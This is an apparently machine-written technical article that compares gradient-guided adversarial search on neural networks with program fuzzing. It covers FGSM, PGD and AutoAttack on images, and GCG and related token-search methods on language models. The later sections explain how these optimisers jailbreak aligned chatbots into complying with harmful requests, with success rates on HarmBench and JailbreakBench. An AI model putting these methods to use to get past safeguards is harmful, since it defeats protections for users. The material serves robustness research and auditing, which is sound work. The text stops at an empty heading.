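# Gradient-Guided Search for Model Failures and Discrete Exploration of Programs

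## Two search problems: inputs that break a model and inputs that crash a program

Gradient-guided search and fuzzing are methods for finding inputs that make software fail. Researchers use gradient-guided search mainly on neural networks, functions whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. They look for a photograph that a classifier mislabels after a change too small for a person to notice (an adversarial perturbation), or for text that gets a chatbot to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. A fuzzer runs an ordinary program on many generated inputs and records crashes and other faults. Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, trace the name to a 1990 tool that produced random characters for other programs to read.

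Both problems involve a space of possible inputs, a small set of them on which the system fails, and a budget of trials. A trial is one run of the program, or one forward pass of the model (one computation of its output), on one candidate input. A file of 100 bytes can take about 10^241 forms. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces drawn from a fixed set. If that set has 32,000 members, a ten-token string added to a prompt can take about 10^45 forms. If a fraction p of all inputs fail and the searcher draws at random, the first failure takes 1/p trials on average. Random search is therefore practical when p is one in a thousand but hopeless when p is one in 10^20. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that people who can only query an AI system have to rely on rules of thumb about which inputs to try.

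Almost every trial is therefore a miss, and search methods differ mainly in what the searcher learns from a miss. Knowing only that an input did no harm rules out just that input. To learn more, the searcher needs information from inside the system.

### Three levels of access

Security researchers sort access to a system into black-box, grey-box and white-box, and Casper and colleagues carry the same terms over to neural networks.

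| Access | Example for a program | Example for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: inputs and outputs only | Feed the program random characters and note whether it crashes | Send prompts to ChatGPT and read the replies |
| Grey-box: some internal feedback from each run | Run it under AFL, a fuzzer that records which parts of the code each input reaches | Read the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens |
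| White-box: possession of the internals | Work out from the code which conditions guard each part, as Microsoft's tool SAGE does | Hold the weights and compute gradients from them |

For models, each level of access includes the weaker ones. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes access to the weights as strictly stronger than access to the probabilities, because anyone with the weights can compute the probabilities. The labels are looser for programs. A developer who fuzzes their own software with AFL usually has the source code, but the fuzzing still counts as grey-box because the label describes the information the tool uses. Manès and colleagues concede that the boundaries are not always clear, because some black-box fuzzers collect a little information about each run and white-box fuzzers often use approximations.

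White-box access also gives the searcher different information in the two cases. The searcher can compute a gradient from a network's weights, but can read the exact conditions in a program's code and usually gets no useful gradient from it.

### What a gradient is, and why a network has a useful one

A function's gradient is the list of rates at which its value changes as each part of its input changes. For example, the gradient of f(x, y) = x² + 3y at x = 2, y = 1 is (4, 3), because near that point f rises 4 units for each unit of x and 3 for each unit of y. Someone who wants to lower f can tell from the gradient, without trying another input, that both x and y should go down and that a small change in x has more effect than the same change in y.

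The slopes also give a prediction, called the first-order estimate, by extending the current slope in a straight line. At x = 2.1 the estimate is 7.4 and the true value is 7.41. At x = 3 the estimate is 11 and the true value is 12. The estimate is accurate nearby and gets worse with distance, which matters a great deal when the inputs are words.

Networks have usable gradients because of what they are made of. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Here is a toy network with two inputs, a and b:

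- h₁ = max(0, 2a − b)
- h₂ = max(0, a + 3b)
- score = 4h₁ − 2h₂

Suppose the network answers "yes" when the score is above zero. At a = 1 and b = 0.5, h₁ is 1.5, h₂ is 2.5 and the score is 1, so the answer is "yes". Multiplying the weights along each route from a to the score and adding the products gives the slope for a, which is 4 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 6. The same calculation for b gives 4 × (−1) − 2 × 3 = −10. Lowering a and raising b by the same small amount t therefore lowers the score by 16t, and any t slightly above 0.0625 changes the answer to "no". The searcher can calculate the failing input this way and needs only one more trial to confirm it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an early attack on image classifiers, likewise shifts every input by the same small amount, each in the direction its slope indicates.

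Having the weights saves more computation as the input gets larger. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Without the weights, a searcher would have to nudge each number in turn to find all the slopes, which would take 150,528 trials. A searcher with the weights can compute every slope in one backward pass through the network, which takes a small multiple of the computation of a forward pass.

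The searcher uses the slope of the toy network's underlying score because the *answer* has no useful slope. The answer is "yes" over one region of inputs and "no" over the rest, so a small change within either region doesn't alter it. In general, the underlying number is a loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the target output, and the search lowers it. For language models the usual loss is cross-entropy, which *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes as the "surprise" of the target tokens. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that token. If a change to the prompt raises that probability from 0.001 to 0.01, the loss falls from 6.9 to 4.6. The model will still almost never write the token, so someone reading only its replies would notice no difference, but the searcher can see the progress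 in the loss.

Gradients are harder to use on tokens than on pixels. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a token is one item from a fixed vocabulary and can't change by a small amount. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) gives this as the reason standard gradient methods cannot act directly on individual tokens. The model converts each token into a list of numbers before its first layer, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. However, a small step along that gradient generally produces numbers that don't correspond to any token.

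### Why a program's crash is flat

For a program containing the line `if (x == 7) crash();`, we can define F(x) as 1 when the program crashes and 0 when it does not. F is 0 at 6, 8 and 2,000,000, and its slope is zero at each of these points, so the slope gives a search at 6 no more guidance than a search at 2,000,000. At 7, F jumps to 1 and has no slope. She, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *NEUZZ*, similarly describe the bug-finding function of a real program as flat plateaus with a few very sharp transitions.

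Random trials do badly here too. If x is a 32-bit integer, a random draw hits 7 on average once in 2^32 tries, or about 4.3 billion. The online textbook The Fuzzing Book timed a small fuzzer at 30,000 trials in 0.34 seconds on a toy program, and at that speed 2^32 trials take thirteen and a half hours. That may be acceptable for one condition, but if the crash depends on two such integers at once, the search would take more than six million years on the same machine.

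There are two well-established ways around the flatness, and both use the program's code. One is to solve the condition. In symbolic execution, a tool runs the program on unknowns instead of values and notes every condition it meets. In *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing*, Godefroid, Levin and Molnar (2008) work through almost the same example, with 10 in place of 7. A run on x = 0 skips the crash, so the tool records x ≠ 7 as the path constraint, the set of conditions an input must satisfy for the program to follow a given path. The tool then negates the condition and passes x = 7 to a constraint solver, which returns the crashing input. This is trivial with one condition, but a large program has far too many paths to enumerate, and the solver cannot handle some of its operations.

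The other way is to measure how close the condition came to being met, which is called branch distance. For an equality, it is the absolute difference between the two sides, here |x − 7|. It is 93 at x = 100, 1 at x = 6 and 0 at the crash, so it shrinks as x approaches 7 from either side. To measure it, the tester has to add code at the comparison that reports the two values. The Fuzzing Book's *Search-Based Fuzzing* lists similar formulas for other comparisons. When a < b is false, the distance is a − b + 1, where the extra 1 stops two equal numbers from counting as success. Using branch distance is similar to using a network's score instead of its answer, since both replace an all-or-nothing outcome with a graded number. A network's training more or less guarantees such a number, but a program may have only a poor one. In the same chapter's example, x² = y² × (x mod 20), a searcher can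 get stuck at a point whose neighbours are all no better.

### Fuzzers are not wholly blind

Black-box fuzzers throw random data at a program, which is how people sometimes describe fuzzing in general. Most fuzzers now in use change their inputs largely at random but use feedback to choose which ones to keep. Google's documentation for its Fuchsia operating system describes this coverage-guided kind as the company's preferred form of fuzzing.

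The fuzzer starts with one or more inputs, called seeds, which are normally valid. It alters a seed, for example by flipping a bit or inserting a character, and runs the program on the result. If the altered input makes the program do something new, the fuzzer adds it to the corpus, the collection of inputs it keeps for further mutation. "New" usually refers to edge coverage, the set of jumps between blocks of code that an input makes the program take. Edges carry more information than blocks. For example, a run through blocks A, B, C, D, E and a run through A, B, D, C, E visit the same five blocks, but only the second jumps from B to D, from D to C and from C to E.

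A fuzzer can reach a crash in far fewer tries if it saves inputs that get partway there. Suppose a program crashes on the input "bad!" and checks the four characters one at a time, in nested conditions. Guessing all four bytes at once means searching 2^32 combinations. A fuzzer that saves an input whenever it passes one more check needs about 256 tries per byte, or roughly a thousand in all, provided that it mutates the right position. The Fuzzing Book's *Greybox Fuzzing* tests this case from the seed "good", with 30,000 trials for each method and a fuzzer that can also insert and delete characters. Without feedback, the fuzzer covered two statements of the program. Feedback added 0.02 seconds to the run and raised coverage to four statements. The fuzzer saved "bo", "baof" and "bad4u" but did not produce "bad!" within its 30,000 trials.

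The gap can be much wider on real software. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, an old design note on AFL, describes the tool's mutation steps as "nominally blind" and says the guidance comes from choosing which inputs to keep. In the note's test on the GNU patch utility, fuzzing without feedback reached 265 edges and AFL's full method reached 2,597. However, coverage doesn't help a fuzzer satisfy `if (x == 7)` when the program compares the whole integer at once, because no partial match adds coverage that would cause the fuzzer to save the input.

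### Three positions and the questions between them

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from this. Most researchers who attack neural networks think gradients let them search directly for a model's failures, so anyone with the weights should use gradients. Casper and colleagues argue for giving auditors white-box access partly because, they say, gradient-based and other white-box attacks are more effective and more efficient.

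Program testers have mostly relied on very many fast discrete trials, with exact solving for the narrow conditions that random changes will not satisfy. Godefroid, Levin and Molnar's *SAGE* (2012) treats the choice between black-box trials and solving as a tradeoff between computation and precision. It recommends using both, and on this view program testing does not need gradients.

Dongdong She and colleagues disagree. Their fuzzer, NEUZZ, uses a technique called neural program smoothing: it trains a neural network to predict a program's edge coverage, then uses the network's gradients to decide which bytes of an input to change. If this works, a tester can overcome the flatness of programs by training a network.

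Researchers disagree about whether this approach beats ordinary fuzzers. She and colleagues reported three times the edge coverage of the grey-box fuzzers they tested over 24-hour runs. Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023) re-evaluated NEUZZ and related tools in *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* and found that the standard grey-box fuzzers almost always performed better.

Gradient-guided and random searches for inputs that break a model need to be compared at equal compute. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) compares Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to shortlist token swaps and then tests them, with a method that draws ten new random tokens each time. In that paper, one round of GCG takes a gradient computation and 128 forward passes, while one round of the random method takes a single forward pass.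 Comparing the methods by number of rounds would therefore greatly overstate the gradient's value.

The two fields also disagree, mostly implicitly, about what a search should aim for. An attack on a model typically lowers the loss for one failure chosen in advance, while a fuzzer rewards any behaviour it has not recorded before. *Registered Report*, a study of AFL's design, found no benefit in relying on a fitness function (a score for how good each input is) alone, and concluded that rewarding novelty is still the best available way to decide which inputs are interesting.

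When a search finds no failures, the system may be sound, or the method may have been unable to reach the fault. Microsoft had fuzzed its code for animated cursors extensively and found nothing wrong, but in April 2007 it had to issue an emergency patch for a critical vulnerability in that code.

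## The case for gradients: small changes to images and other continuous inputs

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a network that classifies an image correctly often misclassifies a copy that differs too little for anyone to see. They treated the search for these failures as an optimization problem. Given a correctly classified image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the network label x + r as l, while keeping every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

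An exact solution is hard to compute, so they minimised a sum instead:

c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

The first term is large when the change is large, and the second is large when the network's output is far from l. They varied the constant c to find the smallest change that still produced the wrong label. They did the minimisation with a version of L-BFGS, a general-purpose algorithm that needs only a function's values and gradient and is not specific to images or neural networks. The core of the case for gradients is that someone who has the weights can look for failures with ordinary optimisation tools like this one.

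Szegedy and colleagues' method of optimizing small changes to an image worked on every image they tried. A typical change of 0.0065 per pixel made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label photographs of other things as ostriches. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, optimized changes averaging 0.058 per pixel caused one small network to make an error on every training image. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused none. They concluded that the failures lie in "pockets" close to ordinary images, which random sampling is unlikely to hit.

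### The fast gradient sign method

L-BFGS computes many gradients for each image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reduced this to one with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The searcher sets a limit ε on how much each pixel may change, then looks for the most damaging change within that limit.

Damage here means a rise in the training loss L, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. (Raising L is the same as lowering −L, so this is still a search that lowers a loss.) For a change δ, the first-order estimate is

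L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

where gᵢ is the slope for pixel i. Each pixel has its own term and its own limit, so the searcher can choose each δᵢ separately. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and is as big as the limit allows, which means δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ). Doing this for every pixel, and writing ∇L for the whole list of slopes, gives the method's formula:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

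A pixel with a steep slope changes by the same amount as one with a shallow slope, because both change by the maximum allowed. If the limit applied to the overall length of the change instead, the best change would follow the gradient, and pixels with steeper slopes would change more.

Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image, to change the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, gave to a photograph. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a maxout network (a network built from piecewise linear units) misclassified 89.4% of the altered test images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is visible, but people can still read the digits because almost every MNIST pixel is close to pure black or pure white. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, a convolutional maxout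 network misclassified 87.15% at ε = 0.1. That ε applies to rescaled data, so it isn't directly comparable with the MNIST value.

### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues thought that networks fail in this way because they are too linear. Suppose a network's score is a weighted sum of its n inputs, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and the average absolute weight is m. Raising each input with a positive weight by ε and lowering each input with a negative weight by ε increases the score by εmn. The same small change to each input therefore shifts the score more as n grows.

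If a score has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and each input can change by at most ε = 0.01, then each input can shift the score by only 0.001, but choosing the right sign for every change shifts it by 1.0. If the searcher picks the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is √1,000 × 0.001, or about 0.03. The chance that all 1,000 random signs are right is 2^−1000, and even a shift of 0.5, which takes 750 right signs, occurs less than once in 10^58 draws.

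The gap also widens with the number of inputs, n, because the shift from following the gradient grows with n, while the shift from a random change grows only with √n. The ratio is about 32 for 1,000 inputs and would be about 388 for a 224-by-224 colour image, which has 150,528 inputs.

The figure of 2^−1000 overstates the gradient's advantage, though, because it assumes the searcher learns nothing between draws. A searcher who could see the score but not the weights could nudge each input in turn, so having the weights saves only about a thousand trials in this example. That is still a large saving if the searcher has many images to process.

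A control experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues suggests that real networks behave somewhat like the example. They tried to teach maxout networks to ignore small changes by training them on MNIST images with random noise added. When the noise was a random ±ε on each pixel, FGSM still caused errors on 86.2% of images, because the noise had rarely changed an image in a direction that causes errors. When they trained on images altered by FGSM instead, the error rate fell to 17.9%.

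### Projected gradient descent

FGSM computes the slopes once, at the original image, and uses them over the whole distance ε. This can overestimate how far the score falls, as in the toy network described earlier, with score = 4h₁ − 2h₂. Starting from a = 1 and b = 0.5, lowering a and raising b, each by t, lowers the score by 16t until t = 0.5. There h₁ reaches zero and stays at zero, and the score falls by only 4 for each further unit of t. At t = 1 the first-order estimate is −15, but the true score is −9. In a large network, some slopes also change sign within the distance ε, so some pixels end up moving in the wrong direction.

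The remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the slopes after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard way to do this:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of its slope's sign.
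3. Project the result onto the allowed range: any pixel more than ε from its original value goes back to the limit, and any pixel outside the valid brightness range goes back to the edge of that range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Restart from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

Suppose a pixel has the value 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, with ε = 8 and α = 2. A random start might put it at 103. Three upward steps take it to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection pulls the last value back to 108. If the slope then changes sign, the next step moves the pixel down to 106, a value FGSM could not have reached.

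Mądry and colleagues used PGD for defence as well as attack. In adversarial training, the developer runs the attack on each training image, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. They formulated this as a min-max problem of finding the weights that minimise the highest loss any allowed change can cause, averaged over all images.

An ordinarily trained MNIST network fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under FGSM at ε = 0.3. Networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained against PGD did much better:

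| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, shorter run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, longest run | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

On CIFAR-10, PGD fooled the network on about ten percentage points more of the images than FGSM did within the same limit, so using only the slopes at the starting point missed many successful attacks. Using the network's own weights also made the attack more effective. When Mądry and colleagues ran the seven-step attack on an independently trained copy of the network and transferred the altered images to the original, the original's accuracy was 64.2%, compared with 50.0% when they attacked it directly.

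A network's loss has many separate peaks within the allowed range, so a search like this could get stuck at a low one. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at peaks that were far apart but almost equally high, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, and therefore that a network that withstands PGD would withstand all such attacks. They acknowledged that their runs could have missed an isolated, much higher peak.

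### How well image classifiers hold up now

PGD, as people ran it in practice, was weaker than the conjecture implied. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, pointed to the fixed step size and the choice of loss as reasons. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving.

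The loss mattered more than the step size. Across the 43 networks in the comparison, the best fixed-step version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD, which adapts the step size, lowered this only to 54.00% with the same loss, but to 48.53% with a new one. Cross-entropy has gradients close to zero when a network assigns nearly all the probability to its answer, and multiplying all of the network's raw scores by a large constant can push the probability that high. This is a simple case of gradient masking, where a model's gradients are useless for search even though inputs that break it exist. The new loss compares the correct label's score with the highest score among the other labels and divides by the spread of the top scores, so multiplying the scores by a constant doesn't change it.

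Croce and Hein combined two versions of Auto-PGD with two older attacks into a package called AutoAttack, which counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. They ran it on 49 published defences and found lower accuracy than originally reported for all but one, by more than ten points for 13 of them. The accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, for example, fell from 47.04% to 44.04%. One of the four attacks, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. It was usually weaker than the others on colour images, but it broke more images than any of the gradient-based attacks on eight of the nine MNIST networks and tied on the ninth. Having a model's weights therefore doesn't guarantee a better search, even on images, where gradients work well.

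AutoAttack is still the usual test for defended image classifiers. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of these classifiers. The leading network on the CIFAR-10 list, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, correctly classified 93.68% of unaltered images and 73.71% under attack at ε = 8/255. An ordinarily trained network on the same list fell from 94.78% to 0.0%. The second-placed entry, MeanSparse, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its design reduced this to 73.10%. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper limit on robustness, because a better search may cause the network to misclassify more images.

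Networks remain harder to defend on larger or more varied image sets. The best known accuracy under attack on RobustBench's list for CIFAR-100, a hundred-class image set, is 42.66%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports an average of 46.69% for 30 defended networks on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, at ε = 4/255, half the limit used for CIFAR. The same networks averaged 73.12% on unaltered photographs, about 8.5 points less than comparable architectures with ordinary training. Defensive training that uses less computation helps less. *SORA* (2026) saves computation by training against one-step attacks, and its small network kept 18.56% accuracy at ε = 8/255 on a hundred-class version of ImageNet.

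Twelve years of work on defences have made gradient-guided attacks on small images less successful but have not stopped them, and a classifier without defences has essentially no protection against them.

### Predicting the gradient instead of computing it

Each step of FGSM or PGD takes a forward pass and a backward pass, and the backward pass is a large part of the computation. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the backward pass with a linear formula that predicts the gradient's direction from a hidden state, the list of numbers an intermediate layer produces while the network processes an input. To fit the formula, Ciosek and colleagues ran full forward and backward passes on a small set of training prompts and recorded the hidden states at one layer together with the true gradients. To attack a new input, they run the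 network only as far as that layer, apply the formula, and take the usual FGSM step with the predicted signs.

The experiments used language models rather than image classifiers. They altered embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, which can change by small amounts just as pixels can. An attack succeeded if the model complied with a harmful request that it had refused before. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the number of prompts processed per second rose from 5.1 to 60.5. Although FGSM's success rate fell from 12.6% to 6.8%, successful attacks per second rose from 0.65 to 4.11.

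The success rates on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, show what the guess costs:

| Model | FGSM, exact | FGSM, predicted | 10-step PGD, exact | 10-step PGD, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 6.8% | 35.6% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5% | 11.6% | 72.1% | 18.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 18.6% | 15.4% | 49.3% | 15.4% |

Ten steps succeed about three times as often as one with exact gradients, but the extra steps add little or nothing with predicted gradients, probably because the errors compound, as Ciosek and colleagues suggest. On JailbreakBench, a second set of requests, none of the predicted-gradient attacks on embeddings succeeded against Qwen3-4B or Llama-2-7B, while exact ten-step PGD succeeded on 30% and 26% of prompts, respectively. Predicted gradients therefore suit someone who wants to find many failures quickly and doesn't mind which requests produce them.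 An auditor checking whether a particular request can get through is better off with exact gradients.

It is a little surprising that the predictions work so well, because in a separate test on Qwen2.5-3B, the predicted slopes had the right sign only about 61% of the time on HarmBench. The example with 1,000 inputs suggests why this may be enough. With 610 signs right and 390 wrong, the score shifts by 0.22, which is far below the 1.0 it would shift if every sign were right, but about seven times the typical random shift.

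The method still needs the model's weights, because fitting the formula takes true gradients. The formula also applies to only one model and one kind of attack. In the cases Ciosek and colleagues timed, the method had to attack 1,280 to 2,113 prompts before the formula saved as much time as it took to fit.

### What the case assumes

FGSM needs a loss that is close to linear over the allowed change. How closely real networks meet this condition is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks made of linear pieces and found that an image and its FGSM-altered copy do not lie on the same piece. The networks were less linear along FGSM's direction than along random ones, and the paper concludes that this refutes the linear explanation proposed by Goodfellow and colleagues.

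This counts against the explanation more than against the method. The loss can rise along most of a path that crosses many linear pieces, and FGSM only needs it to end up high enough. The width of the allowed range probably matters more than exact linearity. Mądry and colleagues found that for small ε the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to get results close to PGD's. As the changes got larger, the successful ones aligned less with the gradient at the original image, and some pointed against it. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it needs the loss to be roughly linear only over that step.

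Both methods also need inputs that can change by small amounts, as pixels and embeddings can but tokens cannot. An attack on embeddings therefore works only for someone who can feed embeddings directly into the model. To produce text that anyone could type, the search has to replace whole tokens, as GCG does, and the gradient at the current token may then poorly predict the effect of the replacement.

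## The case for gradients extended to text: token search and GCG

A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens accepts only 32,000 embeddings at each position, so a gradient step on a token's embedding almost always ends between tokens. A search can optimize the embedding freely, as if it were a pixel, and then round it to the nearest token, but Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) warn in *Fluent dreaming for language models* that rounding can destroy the effect the search achieved. If the step was small, the nearest token is usually the one the search started from, so nothing changes. Rounding after a large step can move the embedding a long way again, to a point where the search never measured the loss.

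The more successful methods keep real tokens in the prompt throughout. They use the gradient to estimate how each possible replacement would change the loss, then swap in a whole token.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

Suppose the token at one position is a, with embedding e_a, and the searcher is thinking of replacing it with b. A backward pass gives g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. The first-order estimate of the loss after the swap is then:

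L(b) ≈ L(a) + g · (e_b − e_a)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the products. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Let g be (−2, 1) and let the current token be "cold":

| Token | Embedding e | g · e | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold (current) | (1, 0.5) | −1.5 | 0 |
| warm | (1.5, 0.5) | −2.5 | −1.0 |
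| sunny | (3, 2.5) | −3.5 | −2.0 |
| grey | (0.5, 1) | 0 | +1.5 |

The last column is the third column minus its entry for "cold". The subtracted value is the same for every candidate at this position, so g · e is enough to rank them.

The third column is called the one-hot gradient. A model normally finds a token's embedding by looking up a row in a table, and a lookup has no slope. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) explains that multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in the token's place and zeros everywhere else, gives the same row and does have a slope. The slope for token v's entry in the one-hot vector is g · e_v, the number in the third column.

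One backward pass gives g at every position, and multiplying each g by the embedding table gives the estimates for the whole vocabulary. For a 20-token string, that makes 640,000 estimates using roughly the compute of one forward and one backward pass.

### From HotFlip to GCG

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate to fool a classifier that read news stories one character at a time. In one example, replacing the last letter of "mood" with a capital P changed the classifier's label for a story about Soweto from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95% confidence).

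Most texts needed several changes, so HotFlip used beam search, which extends a fixed number of partial solutions at once and keeps the best. It scored a series of changes by adding up their estimates, recomputing the gradient after each change. With a beam of 10 and 10 changes, this takes about 100 forward and 100 backward passes. Testing every possible change at each stage, instead of estimating its effect, would take about 1.4 million forward passes for a 200-character text and a 70-character alphabet. HotFlip made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the texts. People could still read the changed texts, and their median accuracy fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%.

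HotFlip ranked competing changes by their estimates alone. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) added exact tests and used the search constructively, to find out what a model already knew about a task such as judging whether a film review is positive. The method added a few "trigger" tokens and a blank to each review, then searched for triggers that made the model fill the blank with a word of the right sentiment. At each step, it took one trigger position, used the estimate to shortlist 10 or 100 replacement tokens, ran the model on each, and kept the best.

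The best triggers for RoBERTa, a fill-in-the-blank model, were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With them, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% with a sentence the researchers wrote by hand. On a test of factual knowledge, AutoPrompt's prompts produced the right answer 43.3% of the time, compared with 34.1% for the best single prompts from earlier work.

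*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) introduced GCG. The one difference from AutoPrompt is that GCG tests replacements at all positions in the same step, while AutoPrompt chooses a position before testing any.

### One step of GCG

Suppose someone asks a model to suggest a name for a boat, and the searcher wants a 20-token suffix that makes the reply begin "Call it Tortoise". The loss is the cross-entropy of those words. With the settings that Zou and colleagues used, a step goes as follows:

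1. Run the model on the request with the current suffix, which at the start might be 20 exclamation marks. Say the loss is 9.2, a probability of about 1 in 10,000.
2. Run one backward pass and compute the one-hot gradient, a table of 20 positions by 32,000 tokens.
3. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative entries. This leaves 5,120 of the 640,000 possible swaps.
4. Draw 512 swaps at random from the shortlist and make 512 copies of the suffix, each with one token changed.
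5. Run a forward pass on every copy to get its exact loss, and keep the copy with the lowest. If that loss is 8.7, the probability has risen to about 1 in 6,000.

Zou and colleagues repeated this 500 times, which takes 256,000 trials. Testing every swap at every step would have taken 320 million.

GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist swaps, then chooses which one to make by measuring the exact loss in trials. If the gradient predicts that one swap will lower the loss by 2.0 and another by 0.3, but trials show that the first raises it by 0.1 and the second lowers it by 0.5, GCG will choose the second. A bad estimate can waste a trial or keep a good swap off the shortlist, but it can't make a tested swap look better than it is. GCG tests none of the 634,880 swaps left off the shortlist in that step. The loss can also rise between steps, because the published algorithm makes the best of the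 512 swaps it tests even if all of them are worse than the current suffix.

GCG is fairly tolerant of a poor gradient because it uses the gradient only to propose token swaps, then tests them on the true loss. Ciosek and colleagues also tried their predicted gradients in GCG, replacing the backward pass but keeping these exact trials. Prediction errors should do less harm here than in their ten-step attacks on embeddings, which didn't check each step against the true loss. Replacing the backward pass also saves less computation in GCG, since a step with the original settings has one backward pass and more than 500 forward passes.

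### How GCG compared with earlier optimizers

In 2023, Zou and colleagues compared GCG with three earlier methods, AutoPrompt, PEZ and GBDA, by testing whether each could make a model produce a given string word for word. They used 100 strings of a kind that developers train chatbots to avoid. PEZ and GBDA relax the choice of token into a continuous problem. Each method had 500 steps to optimize 20 tokens, and AutoPrompt and GCG also had the same shortlist size and number of trials per step.

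| Optimizer | Exact matches, Vicuna-7B | Exact matches, Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88% | 57% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% |
| GBDA | 0% | 0% |

Searching all positions at once made a surprisingly large difference, probably because many positions have no good replacement at a given step, and AutoPrompt spends whole steps on them. The better optimizer matters most when the target is narrow. On a looser test, which counted any reply that went along with the request, AutoPrompt succeeded 95% of the time on Vicuna and GCG 99%, a much smaller gap.

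A more recent comparison supports the general order. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) ranked 14 optimizers by the lowest loss they reached on four open models. Each optimizer had the same computing budget, roughly that of one original GCG run. HotFlip came last by a clear margin, and PEZ and GBDA were also near the bottom. GCG's average rank was about 4.5. Two GCG variants ranked best. PAL, which samples candidates slightly differently, averaged about 3, and MAC, which carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps, averaged about 3.5. Differences below 1.48 were not statistically significant, so PAL's lead over GCG was barely significant and MAC's was not. A version of PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient averaged about 5.

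### Cheaper trials

Almost all of GCG's computation goes into the 512 forward passes. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) moves most of these to a much smaller "draft" model. The draft model, GPT-2 in the main experiments, computes a loss for all 512 candidates, while the target model computes the loss for a small random subset, the probe set. If the two models rank the probe set similarly, the searcher can use the draft model's losses to discard most of the other candidates.

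The search keeps (1 − α) × 512 / R candidates for exact testing, where α is an agreement score between 0 and 1 and R is a constant. With R = 8 and α = 0.75, it tests only 16 candidates on the target model besides the probe set. It still makes the final choice using the target model's losses.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, probe sampling made each step 3.5 times faster. Adding simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a dead end, raised this to 5.6 times. AutoPrompt also ran 1.8 times faster with probe sampling. The success rate on Llama-2 rose from 69% to 81%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the noise from the draft model helps, because plain GCG always takes the best swap it finds and can get stuck.

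### Better shortlists

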